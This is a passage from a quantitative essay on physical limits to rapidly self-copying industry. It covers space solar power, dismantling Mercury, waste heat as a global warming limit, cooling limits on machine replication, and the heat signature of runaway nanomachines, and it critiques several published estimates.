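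Ellery proposes to avoid most launches by having self-copying machines build the satellites on the Moon. Escaping the Moon takes only about 3 MJ per kilogram, much less energy than making the hardware. Lunar soil lacks convenient sources of the trace elements that solar cells need, so Ellery would replace the cells with lenses that heat a metal electrode until it gives off electrons. He would use vacuum tubes to turn the current into microwaves and beam them to Earth. He calculates that supplying 20 terawatts would take 300 billion satellites of one square metre each, in a band about 1.1 km wide around the Earth.

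The simpler technology loses most of the advantage of being in space. Ellery compares 65 watts per square metre for solar power on the ground with 270 for satellites, but the 270 is for solar cells in orbit, before any losses in the microwave link. For his own satellites, he assumes that 10% of the sunlight becomes electricity and half of that remains after conversion and transmission, leaving 68 watts per square metre. However, the power would be steady and the satellites would occupy no land.

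The receiving antennas would still need land. Ellery gives a common safety limit of 230 watts per square metre at the centre of the beam, and an antenna turns about 85% of this into electricity. A square metre of antenna could deliver at most about five times as much as Binder's panel. Covering all the land with antennas would raise the ceiling on power by no more than 2.3 doublings, and all of that power would heat the Earth. To grow much further, an industry would have to collect and use energy in space.

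### Taking Mercury apart

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, or present energy use doubled 44 times. Armstrong and Sandberg work out how an automated industry could collect most of this by turning Mercury into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Smith (2022), in *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm*, also prefers a swarm to a solid shell. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, would come to 3.92 kg per square metre, enough for iron plates half a millimetre thick.

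The scheme begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A tenth of the available energy goes into launching material off the planet, which takes about 9 MJ per kilogram, and the rest goes into refining the material or is lost. Making the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years. The new collectors send power back to Mercury with an overall efficiency of one third, and this power is used to launch more material.

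These numbers imply an energy payback time of less than three days. Each kilogram launched uses 90 MJ in total. Only half of the planet's material is suitable, so if the unsuitable half also has to leave the planet, a square metre of collector takes about 700 MJ. It would deliver 3,000 watts, or 260 MJ a day, and return this energy in 2.7 days. If the unsuitable half stayed behind, payback would take about 1.4 days.

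Such an industry could double in less than two days without the five-year delay, but the equation for growth with a lag gives a doubling time of about eight months. Delay is therefore the scheme's main limit. Even a tenfold increase in the energy needed for each collector would lengthen the doubling time by only 50 to 60%, while cutting the delay to one year would shorten it from eight months to about two.

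Growing from one square kilometre of panels to a complete swarm would take about 55 doublings, or some 37 years at eight months each. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be fully dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. Their time is shorter partly because it ends when the last material leaves the planet, five years before the last collectors start working.

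*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* objects that the launch equipment would melt. Late in the project, the swarm would send a large part of the Sun's output to Mercury. If the Sun's entire output turned to heat there, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away, while the most heat-resistant known material melts at around 4,000 kelvin. Limiting the power to keep the surface cooler would add decades to millennia to the project. At 2,000 kelvin, launching the whole planet would take about 850 years, even if half of the energy went into lifting material rather than the tenth that Armstrong and Sandberg assume.

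The same critique suggests making the collectors lighter so that they need less material from the planet. An iron foil of 100 g per square metre, as light as Binder's film, would require 1.3% of Mercury's mass. Lifting that much at 2,000 kelvin would take about 18 years.

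## Waste heat as a limit on total power on Earth

Waste heat would melt launch equipment on Mercury, but on Earth it becomes a problem at much lower power because crops and people tolerate so little warming. Nearly all the energy an industry uses turns into heat within hours or weeks, except what its products store. Aluminium, for example, keeps the 29 MJ/kg that separated it from oxygen until it corrodes or burns.

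### How the Earth loses heat

Heat can leave the Earth only as infrared radiation, because space contains no air or water to carry it away. The following averages come from Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the latest full report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Sunlight brings 340 watts per square metre, of which clouds, air and ground reflect 100. The Earth absorbs the remaining 240 and radiates about 239 as infrared. The small difference, which warms the planet, exists mainly because people have added greenhouse gases to the air.

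A warmer body radiates more. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power emitted by a perfect radiator as σ × T⁴ watts per square metre, where T is its temperature in kelvin and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. A perfect radiator at 255 kelvin (−18 °C) would emit 239 watts per square metre, the same as the Earth sends to space. The ground and sea are warmer, at about 288 kelvin (15 °C), and emit 398 watts per square metre. But the air absorbs most of this, and most of the radiation that escapes to space comes from higher, colder air.

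If nothing else changed, warming a body at 255 kelvin by one degree would make it radiate 3.8 more watts per square metre. On Earth, however, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps infrared, and melting snow uncovers darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. Including such effects, Forster and colleagues estimate that the Earth sheds only 1.16 more watts per square metre for each degree of warming, with a very likely range of 0.51 to 1.81.

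### Degrees per terawatt

The IPCC chapter describes warming with a simple equation:

ΔN = ΔF + α × ΔT

ΔF is the heat added per square metre, ΔT is the warming, and α is the feedback parameter, here −1.16. ΔN is the remaining imbalance, which falls to zero once the Earth has warmed enough to radiate all the added heat. The final warming is therefore ΔF ÷ 1.16. The Earth's surface area is 510 million square kilometres, so one degree of warming requires 1.16 × 5.1 × 10¹⁴ watts of added heat, or about 590 terawatts (TW).

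| New heat | Watts per m² of the Earth | Final warming | Very likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 TW (today's energy supply) | 0.04 | 0.03 °C | 0.02–0.07 °C |
| 100 TW | 0.2 | 0.17 °C | 0.1–0.4 °C |
| 600 TW | 1.2 | 1 °C | 0.65–2.3 °C |
| 6,000 TW | 12 | 10 °C | 6.5–23 °C |

This range is based only on evidence about climate processes. When Forster and colleagues add evidence from past climates and measured warming, they find that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would very likely warm the Earth by 2 to 5 °C. This narrows the range for 600 TW to 0.6 to 1.5 °C.

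Ten degrees is probably too low an estimate of the warming from 6,000 TW. According to the IPCC chapter, the feedback parameter is expected to weaken as the Earth warms, so the Earth would shed less additional heat with each further degree. With an average of 0.9 instead of 1.16, 6,000 TW would cause 13 °C of warming. Over thousands of years, shrinking ice sheets would add more.

The linear rule fails completely once the air is very hot and humid. Water vapour then absorbs so much infrared that further warming of the surface hardly increases the radiation reaching space. The theoretical maximum for this radiation is roughly 280 to 300 watts per square metre, only 40 to 60 above today's level. Adding more than about 20,000 to 30,000 TW of heat would exceed that maximum, and the Earth would then keep warming until the oceans had evaporated.

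Waste heat also varies widely between regions. Flanner (2009), in *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models*, mapped where people release heat and added it to a climate model. The heat averaged 0.028 watts per square metre over the whole Earth, 0.39 over the continental United States and 0.68 over western Europe, and reached 4.2 in the Netherlands. According to *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a data page from the American research centre UCAR, waste heat in such places is up to 40% as strong as the local effect of carbon dioxide.

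Flanner ran the model until the climate settled. Present-day waste heat and the amount projected for 2040 caused no significant warming across continents, but one scenario for 2100 warmed them by 0.4 to 0.9 °C. Waste heat in that scenario averaged 0.19 watts per square metre over the globe, or almost 100 TW in total, for which the linear rule gives a global warming of only 0.16 °C. An industry concentrated on one continent would therefore heat its surroundings well before it noticeably heated the world.

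### New heat and redirected sunlight

Using energy adds heat to the Earth only if that energy would not otherwise have become heat there. Coal, oil, gas, uranium and deuterium from seawater all add heat when used, because their energy would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Power beamed down from satellites also adds heat, because most of the sunlight they collect would have missed the Earth. Wind turbines and dams do not, because they use energy from sunlight the Earth had already absorbed, which would soon have become heat anyway.

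A nuclear plant that turns 40% of its heat into electricity releases 2.5 watts of new heat for each watt of electricity it delivers, so one degree of warming corresponds to only about 240 TW of nuclear electricity. That is about an eightieth of the power that solar panels over land and sea could deliver.

Burning fossil fuels warms the Earth far more through carbon dioxide than through waste heat. If the upper few hundred metres of the ocean absorbed all the heat from burning all known reserves, they would warm by less than 0.1 °C. The carbon dioxide would warm the world by one or two degrees and keep it warm for centuries.

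Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call computing on solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" because it only redirects existing flows of heat. This is right for wind, but whether it is right for solar depends on how much sunlight the surface under the panels would otherwise reflect.

### Dark panels on bright ground

A solar panel adds heat to the Earth if it reflects less sunlight than the ground it covers. Suppose a panel reflects 10% of the sunlight and the desert sand beneath it reflected 40%. At a site that receives 200 watts per square metre, each square metre of sand absorbed 120 watts, and each square metre of panel absorbs 180. The panel delivers 40 of those watts as electricity, which becomes heat in a factory elsewhere, and the other 140 heat the solar field. Supplying 40 watts of electricity therefore adds 60 watts of heat to the Earth as a whole.

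In general:

new heat per watt delivered = (albedo of the ground − albedo of the panel) ÷ efficiency

Albedo is the share of sunlight that a surface reflects, and efficiency here means the share of sunlight delivered as electricity. A more efficient panel of the same colour adds just as much heat per square metre, because all the sunlight it absorbs eventually becomes heat, but it needs less area for a given output. The table uses typical albedos, a panel albedo of 10% and the 20% efficiency of Binder's film after losses.

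| Source of electricity | Albedo of the ground | New heat per watt delivered | Electricity at 1 °C of warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | | 2.5 W | 240 TW |
| Power beamed from space | | 1.2 W | 500 TW |
| Solar on bright sand | 40% | 1.5 W | 390 TW |
| Solar on ordinary desert | 30% | 1.0 W | 590 TW |
| Solar on grassland | 20% | 0.5 W | 1,200 TW |
| Solar on dark forest | 12% | 0.1 W | 5,900 TW |
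| Solar on the open sea | 6% | −0.2 W | no warming |

These figures are somewhat high for deserts, because air and clouds absorb or send back down some of the light that sand reflects. The figure for forest covers only the change in colour. Clearing the trees would also release their carbon and end the evaporation that cools the ground.

Solar panels on all barren land except ice would deliver about 1,100 TW of electricity and add about as much new heat, enough to warm the Earth by nearly 2 °C. On average, land reflects perhaps a quarter of the sunlight that reaches it, counting land under snow and ice. Covering all land with panels would deliver 6,000 TW of electricity and add about 4,500 TW of heat, which would warm the Earth by 7 or 8 °C. A nuclear industry that delivered the same electricity would add 15,000 TW of heat. Solar power therefore allows a larger industry for the same warming,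 but its growth is still limited by warming as well as by land area.

A very large solar field could also change the weather nearby, which these energy balances can't predict. Air rises over hot, dark ground, and other air flows in to replace it. If that air came from the sea, it could bring rain to the desert. Plants would then grow between the panels and, being darker than sand, absorb still more sunlight. Other regions could lose rain as the winds shifted.

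Panel makers could avoid part of the warming with a coating that reflects the longest infrared wavelengths in sunlight, which silicon can't use. These wavelengths carry about a fifth of sunlight's energy, so reflecting them would raise a panel's albedo from 10% to nearly 30%, about the same as ordinary desert. The coating would also keep the panel cooler, which slightly raises its output. It would lengthen the energy payback time unless it took little energy to make.

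### Warming lags behind power

The temperatures given so far are those the Earth would reach after centuries. The oceans cause most of the delay, having taken up 91% of the extra heat since 1971, according to Forster and colleagues.

At 6,000 TW, industry releases 1.9 × 10²³ joules a year. How fast this warms the surface depends on how much water absorbs the heat. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, use an effective heat capacity of 4.76 × 10²³ joules per degree, which gives 0.4 °C a year. This is the heat capacity of roughly the top 320 metres of water, which suits gradual warming over decades. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, a study of runaway nanomachines, puts the heat capacity of all the oceans at 6 × 10²⁴ joules per degree. Warming all of that water evenly would raise its temperature by only 0.03 °C a year, but the deep ocean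 takes centuries to mix with the surface.

If the heating began suddenly, it would at first warm little more than the top layer of the ocean, which wind and waves keep mixed. A layer 70 metres deep has a heat capacity of about 10²³ joules per degree, so 6,000 TW would initially warm it by 1.8 °C a year. Some heat would escape to space and some would sink deeper, so the warming would be about 1.5 °C after the first year and around 5 °C after a decade. The rest of the warming would take centuries.

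A fast-growing industry would be using a lot of power before much of this warming appeared. The next table treats the ocean as a 70-metre layer that loses 2.2 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, partly to space and partly to deeper water. The 2.2 figure comes from the IPCC chapter's estimate of how much the Earth warms while carbon dioxide is still rising.

| Doubling time | Time from 600 to 6,000 TW | Warming on reaching 6,000 TW | Final warming at 6,000 TW |
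|---|---|---|---|
| 16 days | 53 days | 0.1 °C | 10 °C |
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 1.8 °C | 10 °C |
| 10 years | 33 years | 4.5 °C | 10 °C |

An industry that doubled every 16 days would have warmed the Earth by about 0.01 °C when it passed 600 TW, a level that would eventually warm it by 1 °C if sustained. Thermometers couldn't detect that 0.01 °C against normal year-to-year variation. Anyone who wanted to keep the industry below a temperature limit would have to add up the heat output of its power stations and the area of its panels, and stop construction while the climate still seemed normal.

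The delay also makes mistakes easier to correct. Machines stop producing waste heat when they shut down, whereas carbon dioxide from a power station keeps trapping heat long after the station closes. If an industry ran at 6,000 TW for two months and then shut down, the surface would warm by only about 0.3 °C and would lose most of that warming within several years.

### Published limits

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson argued in 2008 that waste heat would become a problem even if people stopped emitting greenhouse gases. He estimated that it would warm Earth by about 3 °C within a thousand years. By the linear rule, 3 °C of warming requires nearly 1,800 TW, which energy use would reach in about 450 years if it grew by 1% a year from today's level. His estimate is therefore plausible if growth continues and all the energy is new heat.

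The blog post *limits to clean energy* (2008) points out that Chaisson's conclusion depends on his growth assumptions. It estimates that if everyone used as much power as Americans do, the heat would come to about a third of a watt per square metre. At about 10 kilowatts each, 8 billion people would produce only half that much heat, which would cause less than 0.2 °C of warming. Waste heat would therefore stay far below the limit if everyone lived as Americans do today, but an industry that kept copying itself would reach Chaisson's 3 °C after six or seven doublings.

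*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) examines how long an Earth-like planet could stay habitable if its inhabitants' energy use kept growing. It considers warming of 6, 12 and 42 °C. Under the linear rule, these would require about 3,600, 7,100 and 25,000 TW, although the last figure is in the range where the rule fails. At 1% growth a year, power use would reach these levels in 520 to 720 years. If the industry doubled every year, it would pass all three within eleven years.

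They include solar power, but assume perfectly efficient panels and an albedo of 30% everywhere. On those assumptions, a panel adds 0.3 watts of heat for each watt it delivers. The Earth reflects about 30% of sunlight, but most of that reflection is from clouds and air. According to Forster and colleagues, 185 watts per square metre reach the surface, which reflects 25 of them, or 14%. The figure of 0.3 watts is therefore too low by a factor of three to five for real panels in deserts, and too high for panels at sea.

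In a much older estimate, made for nanomachines, Freitas (1999) in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* puts the most heat that people could safely release at about 1,000 TW. He notes that plants use about 100 TW and that climatologists had speculated that 2,000 TW might melt the polar ice caps, and he calls his figure fairly liberal. This reasoning is thin, but the figure is sensible, since the linear rule gives 1.7 °C of warming for 1,000 TW. At the power density he expects, the limit would allow about 100 million tonnes of working nanomachines, or 10 kg per person. Ordinary industrial machines that use 10 watts per kilogram could total a thousand times that mass.

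Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, define a "Kelvin Limit" at which waste heat brings the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. They calculate that world energy use, starting at 633 exajoules a year (20 TW) and growing by 15% a year, would reach this limit within 67 years. But 15% is the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, which they put at 1.5% of world electricity consumption in 2024. If only AI's electricity use grew at 15%, starting from about 0.05 TW, it would reach the limit in about 107 years.

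The formula also mixes two kinds of temperature. It starts from 255 kelvin, the temperature at which the Earth radiates to space, and ends at 373 kelvin, which is meant to be the temperature of the ground. Starting from the ground's current 288 kelvin shortens the time from 67 to 62 years. Neither version allows for water vapour. The original formula's limit corresponds to about 430,000 TW, more than ten times the level at which the Earth could no longer shed the heat.

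The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable long before its surface reached 373 kelvin, so the 67 years is an upper bound on how long the growth that Nachtrieb and Smith assume could last. If all energy use grew at 15% a year and all of it were new heat, it would reach the one-degree level in about 23 years. If only AI's energy use grew that fast, reaching that level would take about 63 years.

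Zhu and Zhu make the most alarming claim in their second paper, where they propose AI's waste heat as a tenth "planetary boundary", alongside nine limits on human damage to the environment. They say that the world is 0.3 °C away from 1.5 °C of warming, which they treat as the start of irreversible ecological collapse. Multiplying 0.3 °C by the heat capacity they use gives 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth is gaining 2.19 × 10²² joules a year, and at that rate the remaining warming would take 6.5 years.

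The division is correct, but the Earth is gaining most of this heat because greenhouse gases trap the sun's heat, not because of waste heat. All human energy use comes to about 3% of the yearly gain, and AI's electricity use to less than a hundredth of a per cent. To add as much heat as the present imbalance, AI would have to use about 690 TW, some 15,000 times as much as in 2024. Zhu and Zhu also call AI's heat a minor factor today. Their figure of 6.5 years is a rough estimate of when greenhouse warming will pass 1.5 °C, and it implies 0.3 °C of warming in that time, which is well above the recent rate. It can't be used to estimate how large an industry the Earth can cool.

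*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues the opposite, that fundamental physical limits are very unlikely to block explosive growth caused by AI this century because the economy is so far from them. This seems right for the start of such growth, since energy use could increase about thirtyfold before its heat caused one degree of warming. It is less convincing for the whole century, because energy use growing at 30% a year, as solar power does now, would rise thirtyfold in 13 years. After that, growth could continue only if the industry used sunlight over dark ground, used less energy for each product or left the Earth.

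### Whose tolerance sets the ceiling?

Physics determines how much each terawatt of heat warms the Earth, but the acceptable amount of warming depends on who or what has to live with it. Greenhouse gases have already caused part of that warming. Forster and colleagues calculate that people had warmed the Earth by 1.29 °C by 2019. A 2 °C limit would then have left room for about 0.7 °C more, or 420 TW of new heat, and only if greenhouse warming had stopped at once.

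Crops are among the first things warming harms. In many regions, maize and wheat lose several per cent of their yield for each degree, and farmers can offset only part of this with new varieties and planting dates. People can cool buildings, but someone outdoors can't survive for long when the air is too hot and humid for sweat to evaporate. With 10 °C of warming, many places where people now live would have such days.

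Machines tolerate much more warming than people do. Ordinary electronics can work in air at 50 or 60 °C, and motors and furnaces can run hotter. An industry with no people or crops to protect might operate with tens of degrees of warming, up to the point at which water vapour stops the Earth from shedding more heat. Allowing that much warming would raise the limit on total power from 420 TW to more than 20,000 TW, a factor of about 50.

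A factor of 50 is less than six doublings. An industry that ignored the harm to living things could grow for about six more years at one doubling a year, or about three months at 16 days per doubling. Whoever controls the industry might therefore lose little growing time by respecting the lower limit, although they would give up 98% of the industry's possible size on Earth.

### Making room for more heat

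Removing carbon dioxide would create more room for waste heat than most other measures. The carbon dioxide people have added traps 2.16 watts per square metre, according to the IPCC chapter. Removing it all would let the Earth shed another 1,100 TW at the same temperature. This might mean removing about 2 trillion tonnes, since the oceans would release some of what they have absorbed. At 8 MJ per kilogram, an optimistic figure for present methods, removal would take 1.6 × 10²² joules, or about ten months of output from a 600 TW industry. The industry would also need somewhere to store the carbon.

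Going further would gain little, because plants need carbon dioxide, and evaporation returns water vapour, the strongest greenhouse gas, to the air. Freitas calculates that even an Earth with no atmosphere could shed only about 20,000 TW of additional heat at its present surface temperature.

Reflecting more sunlight would also allow more waste heat. To offset 600 TW, the Earth would have to reflect another 1.2 watts per square metre, which means raising its albedo by about a third of a percentage point. Particles in the air, mostly from pollution, already reflect or block a net 1.1 watts per square metre or so, which offsets nearly 560 TW of warming. Deliberately adding particles high in the atmosphere could do the same with less harm to people's lungs, but they fall out within a year or two, so someone would have to keep replacing them.

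If white sheeting on the ground raised a desert's albedo from 30% to 80%, it would reflect about 100 more watts per square metre. Reflecting an extra 600 TW would therefore take at least 6 million square kilometres, or two-thirds of the Sahara. Solar panels covering the same area would deliver only 240 TW.

Shades in space seem to need little energy by comparison. To offset 6,000 TW, shades between the Earth and the Sun would have to block 4.9% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which would take an area of about 6.3 million square kilometres. At 100 g per square metre, the weight of Binder's solar film, they would weigh 630 million tonnes. If putting them in position took twice the 500 MJ per kilogram needed to reach low orbit, the launches would use little more than a day's output of the 6,000 TW industry. However, a rocket that carries 100 tonnes would have to make more than six million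 flights. The shades would also have to steer constantly, because sunlight would push on such thin material.

Freitas rejects sunshades because he thinks they would devastate photosynthesis or the climate while leaving the heat at the surface almost unchanged. That seems too strong for a shade that blocks 5% of the light. Passing clouds dim the light far more, and the shade could be made of a material that blocks mainly infrared, which plants don't use. He is right, though, that shades can't remove heat from the places where machines release it. They would cool the whole Earth, including forests and seas without any industry, while the industrial regions stayed hot. Rain depends on such temperature differences, so the climate would change even if the average temperature did not. His objection is much stronger at higher power, because offsetting 60,000 TW would mean blocking about half of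 all sunlight.

Freitas sees progress in space as the only lasting way around the limit. In their first paper, Zhu and Zhu recommend moving data centres off the Earth to keep their heat away from living things, provided that each one saves more heat than its launch releases. In their second, they say that launch and cooling in space are too demanding for this to help on a large scale. The launch heat looks like a small obstacle. If launch releases 500 MJ per kilogram, moving a computer that uses 100 watts per kilogram to orbit would spare the Earth more heat than the launch added after about two months. For a machine that uses 10 watts per kilogram, this would take about a year and seven months.

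Computing is the easiest work to move off Earth because its results weigh nothing. Products made in space would heat the Earth when they were brought back. A kilogram falling to Earth from the distance of the Moon arrives at about 11 kilometres per second and releases some 60 MJ as heat in the air or on the ground. Making a kilogram of industrial robot on Earth takes 54 MJ, so importing ordinary machinery from space would heat the Earth about as much as making it here. The machines would then produce heat for as long as they worked.

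## Cooling as a limit on how fast machines can copy themselves

A machine that copies itself quickly also has to shed heat quickly, and it can overheat long before the planet does. Suppose it takes e joules to make a kilogram of copy, and a machine makes its own mass in a time τ. Nearly all of that energy becomes heat, so each kilogram of machine has to shed about:

heat per kilogram = e ÷ τ

At the rule-of-thumb 100 MJ/kg, a machine that copies itself in a day sheds 1.2 kilowatts of heat per kilogram, about the output of a small fan heater. One that copies itself in an hour sheds 28 kilowatts per kilogram. The next table gives rough values of this rate for familiar machines and organisms, and the time each would take to release 100 MJ/kg.

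| Machine or organism | Heat (W/kg) | Time to release 100 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| Person at rest | 1.4 | 2.3 years |
| Computer server | 80 | 14 days |
| Hovering hummingbird | 200 | 6 days |
| Car engine at full power | 1,500 | 19 hours |
| Dividing *E. coli* | 10,000 | 3 hours |
| Jet engine at take-off | 20,000 | 1.4 hours |
| Bare processor chip | 500,000 | 3 minutes |

A jet engine can run this hot because more than a tonne of air flows through it every second. A processor chip weighing a gram or two needs a metal heat sink several hundred times as heavy. The value for *E. coli* is lower than the 40 kilowatts per kilogram calculated earlier because it includes the mass of the cell's water, which Freitas and Merkle seem to leave out.

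Ordinary industry is far below these limits. Machinery that takes 54 MJ/kg to make and doubles every 16 days gives off an average of 27 watts of heat per kilogram, a third as much per kilogram as a server. Cooling starts to matter when copying takes days, and it becomes one of the main design problems when copying takes hours.

Copying faster can also take more energy per copy. When friction is proportional to speed, a part that moves ten times as fast wastes ten times as much energy on each movement and makes ten times as many movements per second. It therefore gives off a hundred times as much heat per second.

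### Crowded machines

Machines packed together on a floor or a field can lose heat only through the surface of the whole layer, unless a coolant flows between them. If the layer weighs M kilograms per square metre, it produces M × e ÷ τ watts per square metre. The surroundings can carry off at most q watts per square metre, so the greatest mass per square metre is:

M = q × τ ÷ e

A surface at 60 °C in surroundings at 20 °C loses about 250 watts per square metre by radiation and a similar amount to still air. A strong fan raises the total to roughly 2,000 watts per square metre, and fast-flowing water can remove about 100,000. The table uses these values and 100 MJ/kg.

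| Copying time | Still air and radiation | Fan | Flowing water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 160 kg/m² | 630 kg/m² | 32,000 kg/m² |
| 30 days | 13 kg/m² | 52 kg/m² | 2,600 kg/m² |
| 1 day | 0.4 kg/m² | 1.7 kg/m² | 86 kg/m² |
| 1 hour | 18 g/m² | 72 g/m² | 3.6 kg/m² |

Machines cooled by still air could copy themselves in an hour only if they weighed less per square metre of ground than a sheet of kitchen foil. If each copy took a year, the same air could cool a floor of fairly heavy machine tools.

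Pipes and ducts can carry heat out of a factory with machines stacked many floors high, but the surroundings must still absorb it. At 100 MJ/kg, making a kilogram of machinery releases enough heat to warm 2.4 tonnes of water by 10 °C or evaporate about 40 kg of it. With the same 10 °C rise, a river that carries 1,000 cubic metres a second could cool 13 million tonnes of machinery that copied itself in a year, but only 36,000 tonnes that did so in a day.

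An industry that spreads its machines evenly among its own solar panels runs short of energy before it runs short of cooling. Binder's film delivers 40 watts per square metre, less than a tenth of the heat that still air and radiation can remove at 60 °C. That is enough for only 35 g of machinery per square metre to copy itself in a day. Local cooling limits growth where power lines, fuel or reactors supply a site with much more energy than its sunlight does.

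### Does small size help?

Smaller machines have more surface area per kilogram. A cube one metre wide with twice the density of water has 0.003 square metres of surface per kilogram, and a cube one micrometre wide has 3,000. If every face sheds 500 watts per square metre, the one-metre cube needs about two years to release 100 MJ/kg of heat. A one-centimetre cube needs eight days, a one-millimetre cube 19 hours and a one-micrometre cube about a minute. The shortest copying time is proportional to the machine's width, as in Moore's argument about collecting sunlight.

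Tiny machines can shed heat this quickly only while they stay apart. A layer of one-micrometre machines packed one millimetre deep weighs 2 kg per square metre. The same air can remove only 250 watts per kilogram from it, so copying takes at least 4.6 days instead of a minute. A solid plate of the same thickness would have the same limit. Compost heaps show the same effect: the middle of a large heap can reach 60 or 70 °C, even though the microbes heating it are tiny.

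Organisms of different sizes fit the heat formula. Freitas and Merkle note that an animal's power use rises with the three-quarter power of its mass, while its reproduction time rises with the fourth root. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another therefore uses a tenth as much power per kilogram but takes ten times as long to reproduce, so both use the same energy per kilogram over one reproduction time. Freitas and Merkle suggest checking whether machines would follow the same rule.

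Large machines spread thinly over the ground can shed as much heat as small machines with the same total mass covering the same area. Freitas and Merkle list unrestricted disposal of waste energy among the conditions for continued exponential growth. Once machines block one another's cooling, each doubling takes longer.

### Heat in molecular manufacturing

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed factories that would build products molecule by molecule. Freitas and Merkle describe the desktop version from his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. It would weigh about 1 kg and take in a solution of small organic molecules. Tiny mills would join these into blocks about a micrometre wide, and progressively larger arms would assemble the blocks into a product. The factory could make a kilogram of products in about an hour, so it could copy itself in that time if it could make all its own parts.

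Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, puts the factory's waste heat at 1.1 kilowatts, or 4 MJ per kilogram. This is a twenty-fifth of the rule of thumb, but it excludes the energy needed to make the molecules the factory starts from. A box 20 cm wide would have to shed 4,600 watts per square metre, which would require a powerful fan or running water. Rintamaki is sceptical of the one-hour figure because nobody is close to building such an assembly line and because later work found more sources of friction in nanoscale machinery than Drexler had counted.

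Estimates of the energy needed for molecular manufacturing differ by about five orders of magnitude. Freitas and Merkle cite Drexler for a range from 0.1 MJ/kg, for nearly reversible processes, to 100 MJ/kg. They calculate 3,800 to 15,000 MJ/kg for their own first-generation assembler. To copy itself in an hour, a machine that needed 0.1 MJ/kg would have to shed 28 watts of heat per kilogram, while their assembler would have to shed 1 to 4 megawatts per kilogram. Without knowing the energy per copy, we can't say whether heat would stop molecular machines from copying themselves in an hour.

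The heat also depends on what the parts do. Freitas estimates that turning bearings give off about 100,000 watts per cubic metre, and manipulator arms in continuous use about a billion. A layer of working arms more than half a micrometre thick would therefore produce more than 500 watts per square metre.

Drexler proposed cooling such dense machinery by pumping a liquid through it that carries tiny packages of ice, much as blood carries red cells. According to Rintamaki, this could remove 100 kilowatts from a cubic centimetre. Each cubic metre of the mixture absorbs 120 MJ as the ice melts, so the cubic centimetre would need about 0.8 litres of coolant a second. This only moves the heat out of the machine. A refrigerator outside has to freeze the ice again, and it would need more than 200 square metres of surface to release the heat at 500 watts per square metre.

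Running hotter would let the machines shed more heat but would make them less accurate. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas gives the example of a force sensor 10 nanometres wide, which reads wrongly 0.2% of the time at 300 kelvin, 3% at 500 kelvin and 16% at 1,000 kelvin. He therefore considers a copying time of one second probably unachievable and takes 100 seconds as a more reasonable minimum.

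### Machines that consume the biosphere

Freitas wrote that paper to examine the fear that tiny self-copying machines might escape and turn all living things into copies of themselves, often called the "gray goo" problem. Living matter would supply their carbon and energy. Ignoring heat, he calculated that the descendants of a single machine that copied itself every 100 seconds could consume the biosphere in about two hours.

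If copying takes 100 MJ/kg, heat makes a copying time of 100 seconds impossible, because it would require a megawatt per kilogram, twice the highest power density Freitas gives for nanomachine designs. Even if each machine could withstand that, all of them together would heat the Earth. Freitas treated the planet as a nearly perfect radiator and calculated how long the last doubling would have to take to keep the Earth below a given temperature.

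| Average temperature of the Earth | 100 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (4 °C of warming in his model) | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 373 K (water boils) | 12 days | 1 day | 17 minutes |

At temperatures above the boiling point of water, the machines would lose the wet living matter they were meant to digest, but at lower temperatures they could replicate more slowly to avoid detection. At 300 kelvin, the population would reach the heat limit when it weighed about 50 million tonnes, a hundred-thousandth of all living matter. Its total heat output could then no longer rise, so each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. The remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months. Freitas concluded that infrared satellites could give ample warning.

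His conversion times are too long by his own figures. They assume 100 MJ for each kilogram of the 5 trillion tonnes of living matter, or 5 × 10²³ joules in total. But he calculates that burning all of it would release only about 10²³ joules, so the machines couldn't get that much energy from it. With 10²³ joules, his model gives a total conversion time of about four months at 4 °C of warming and three weeks at 300 kelvin.

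The global temperature would also give little early warning. In the first months, most of the heat could go into the sea, and 10²³ joules would warm its top 70 metres by only about one degree. Freitas expects the heat to stay close to the machines instead, because still air conducts heat badly. He calculates that if the machines took six months to consume the biosphere, the plants they covered would be about 4 °C warmer than the air one centimetre away. He spreads the heat over land and sea, but nearly all living matter is on land, and the same formula gives about 15 °C for land alone. That is probably too high, because sunlight already brings the ground four times as much heat as the machines would, and the wind carries most of it away. Even one or two degrees of warming over a whole forest would probably show up in satellite images, particularly at night.

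The case for early detection is weaker at sea. Freitas calculates that machines growing on the seabed would warm the water measurably if they released 0.005 watts per square metre, which would reveal a population of only 20,000 tonnes. But he also gives the natural heat flow from the Earth's interior as 0.05 watts per square metre, ten times as much. His calculation assumes that the water doesn't mix. If it didn't, this natural heat would already have produced a far larger temperature difference than the one he wants to detect.

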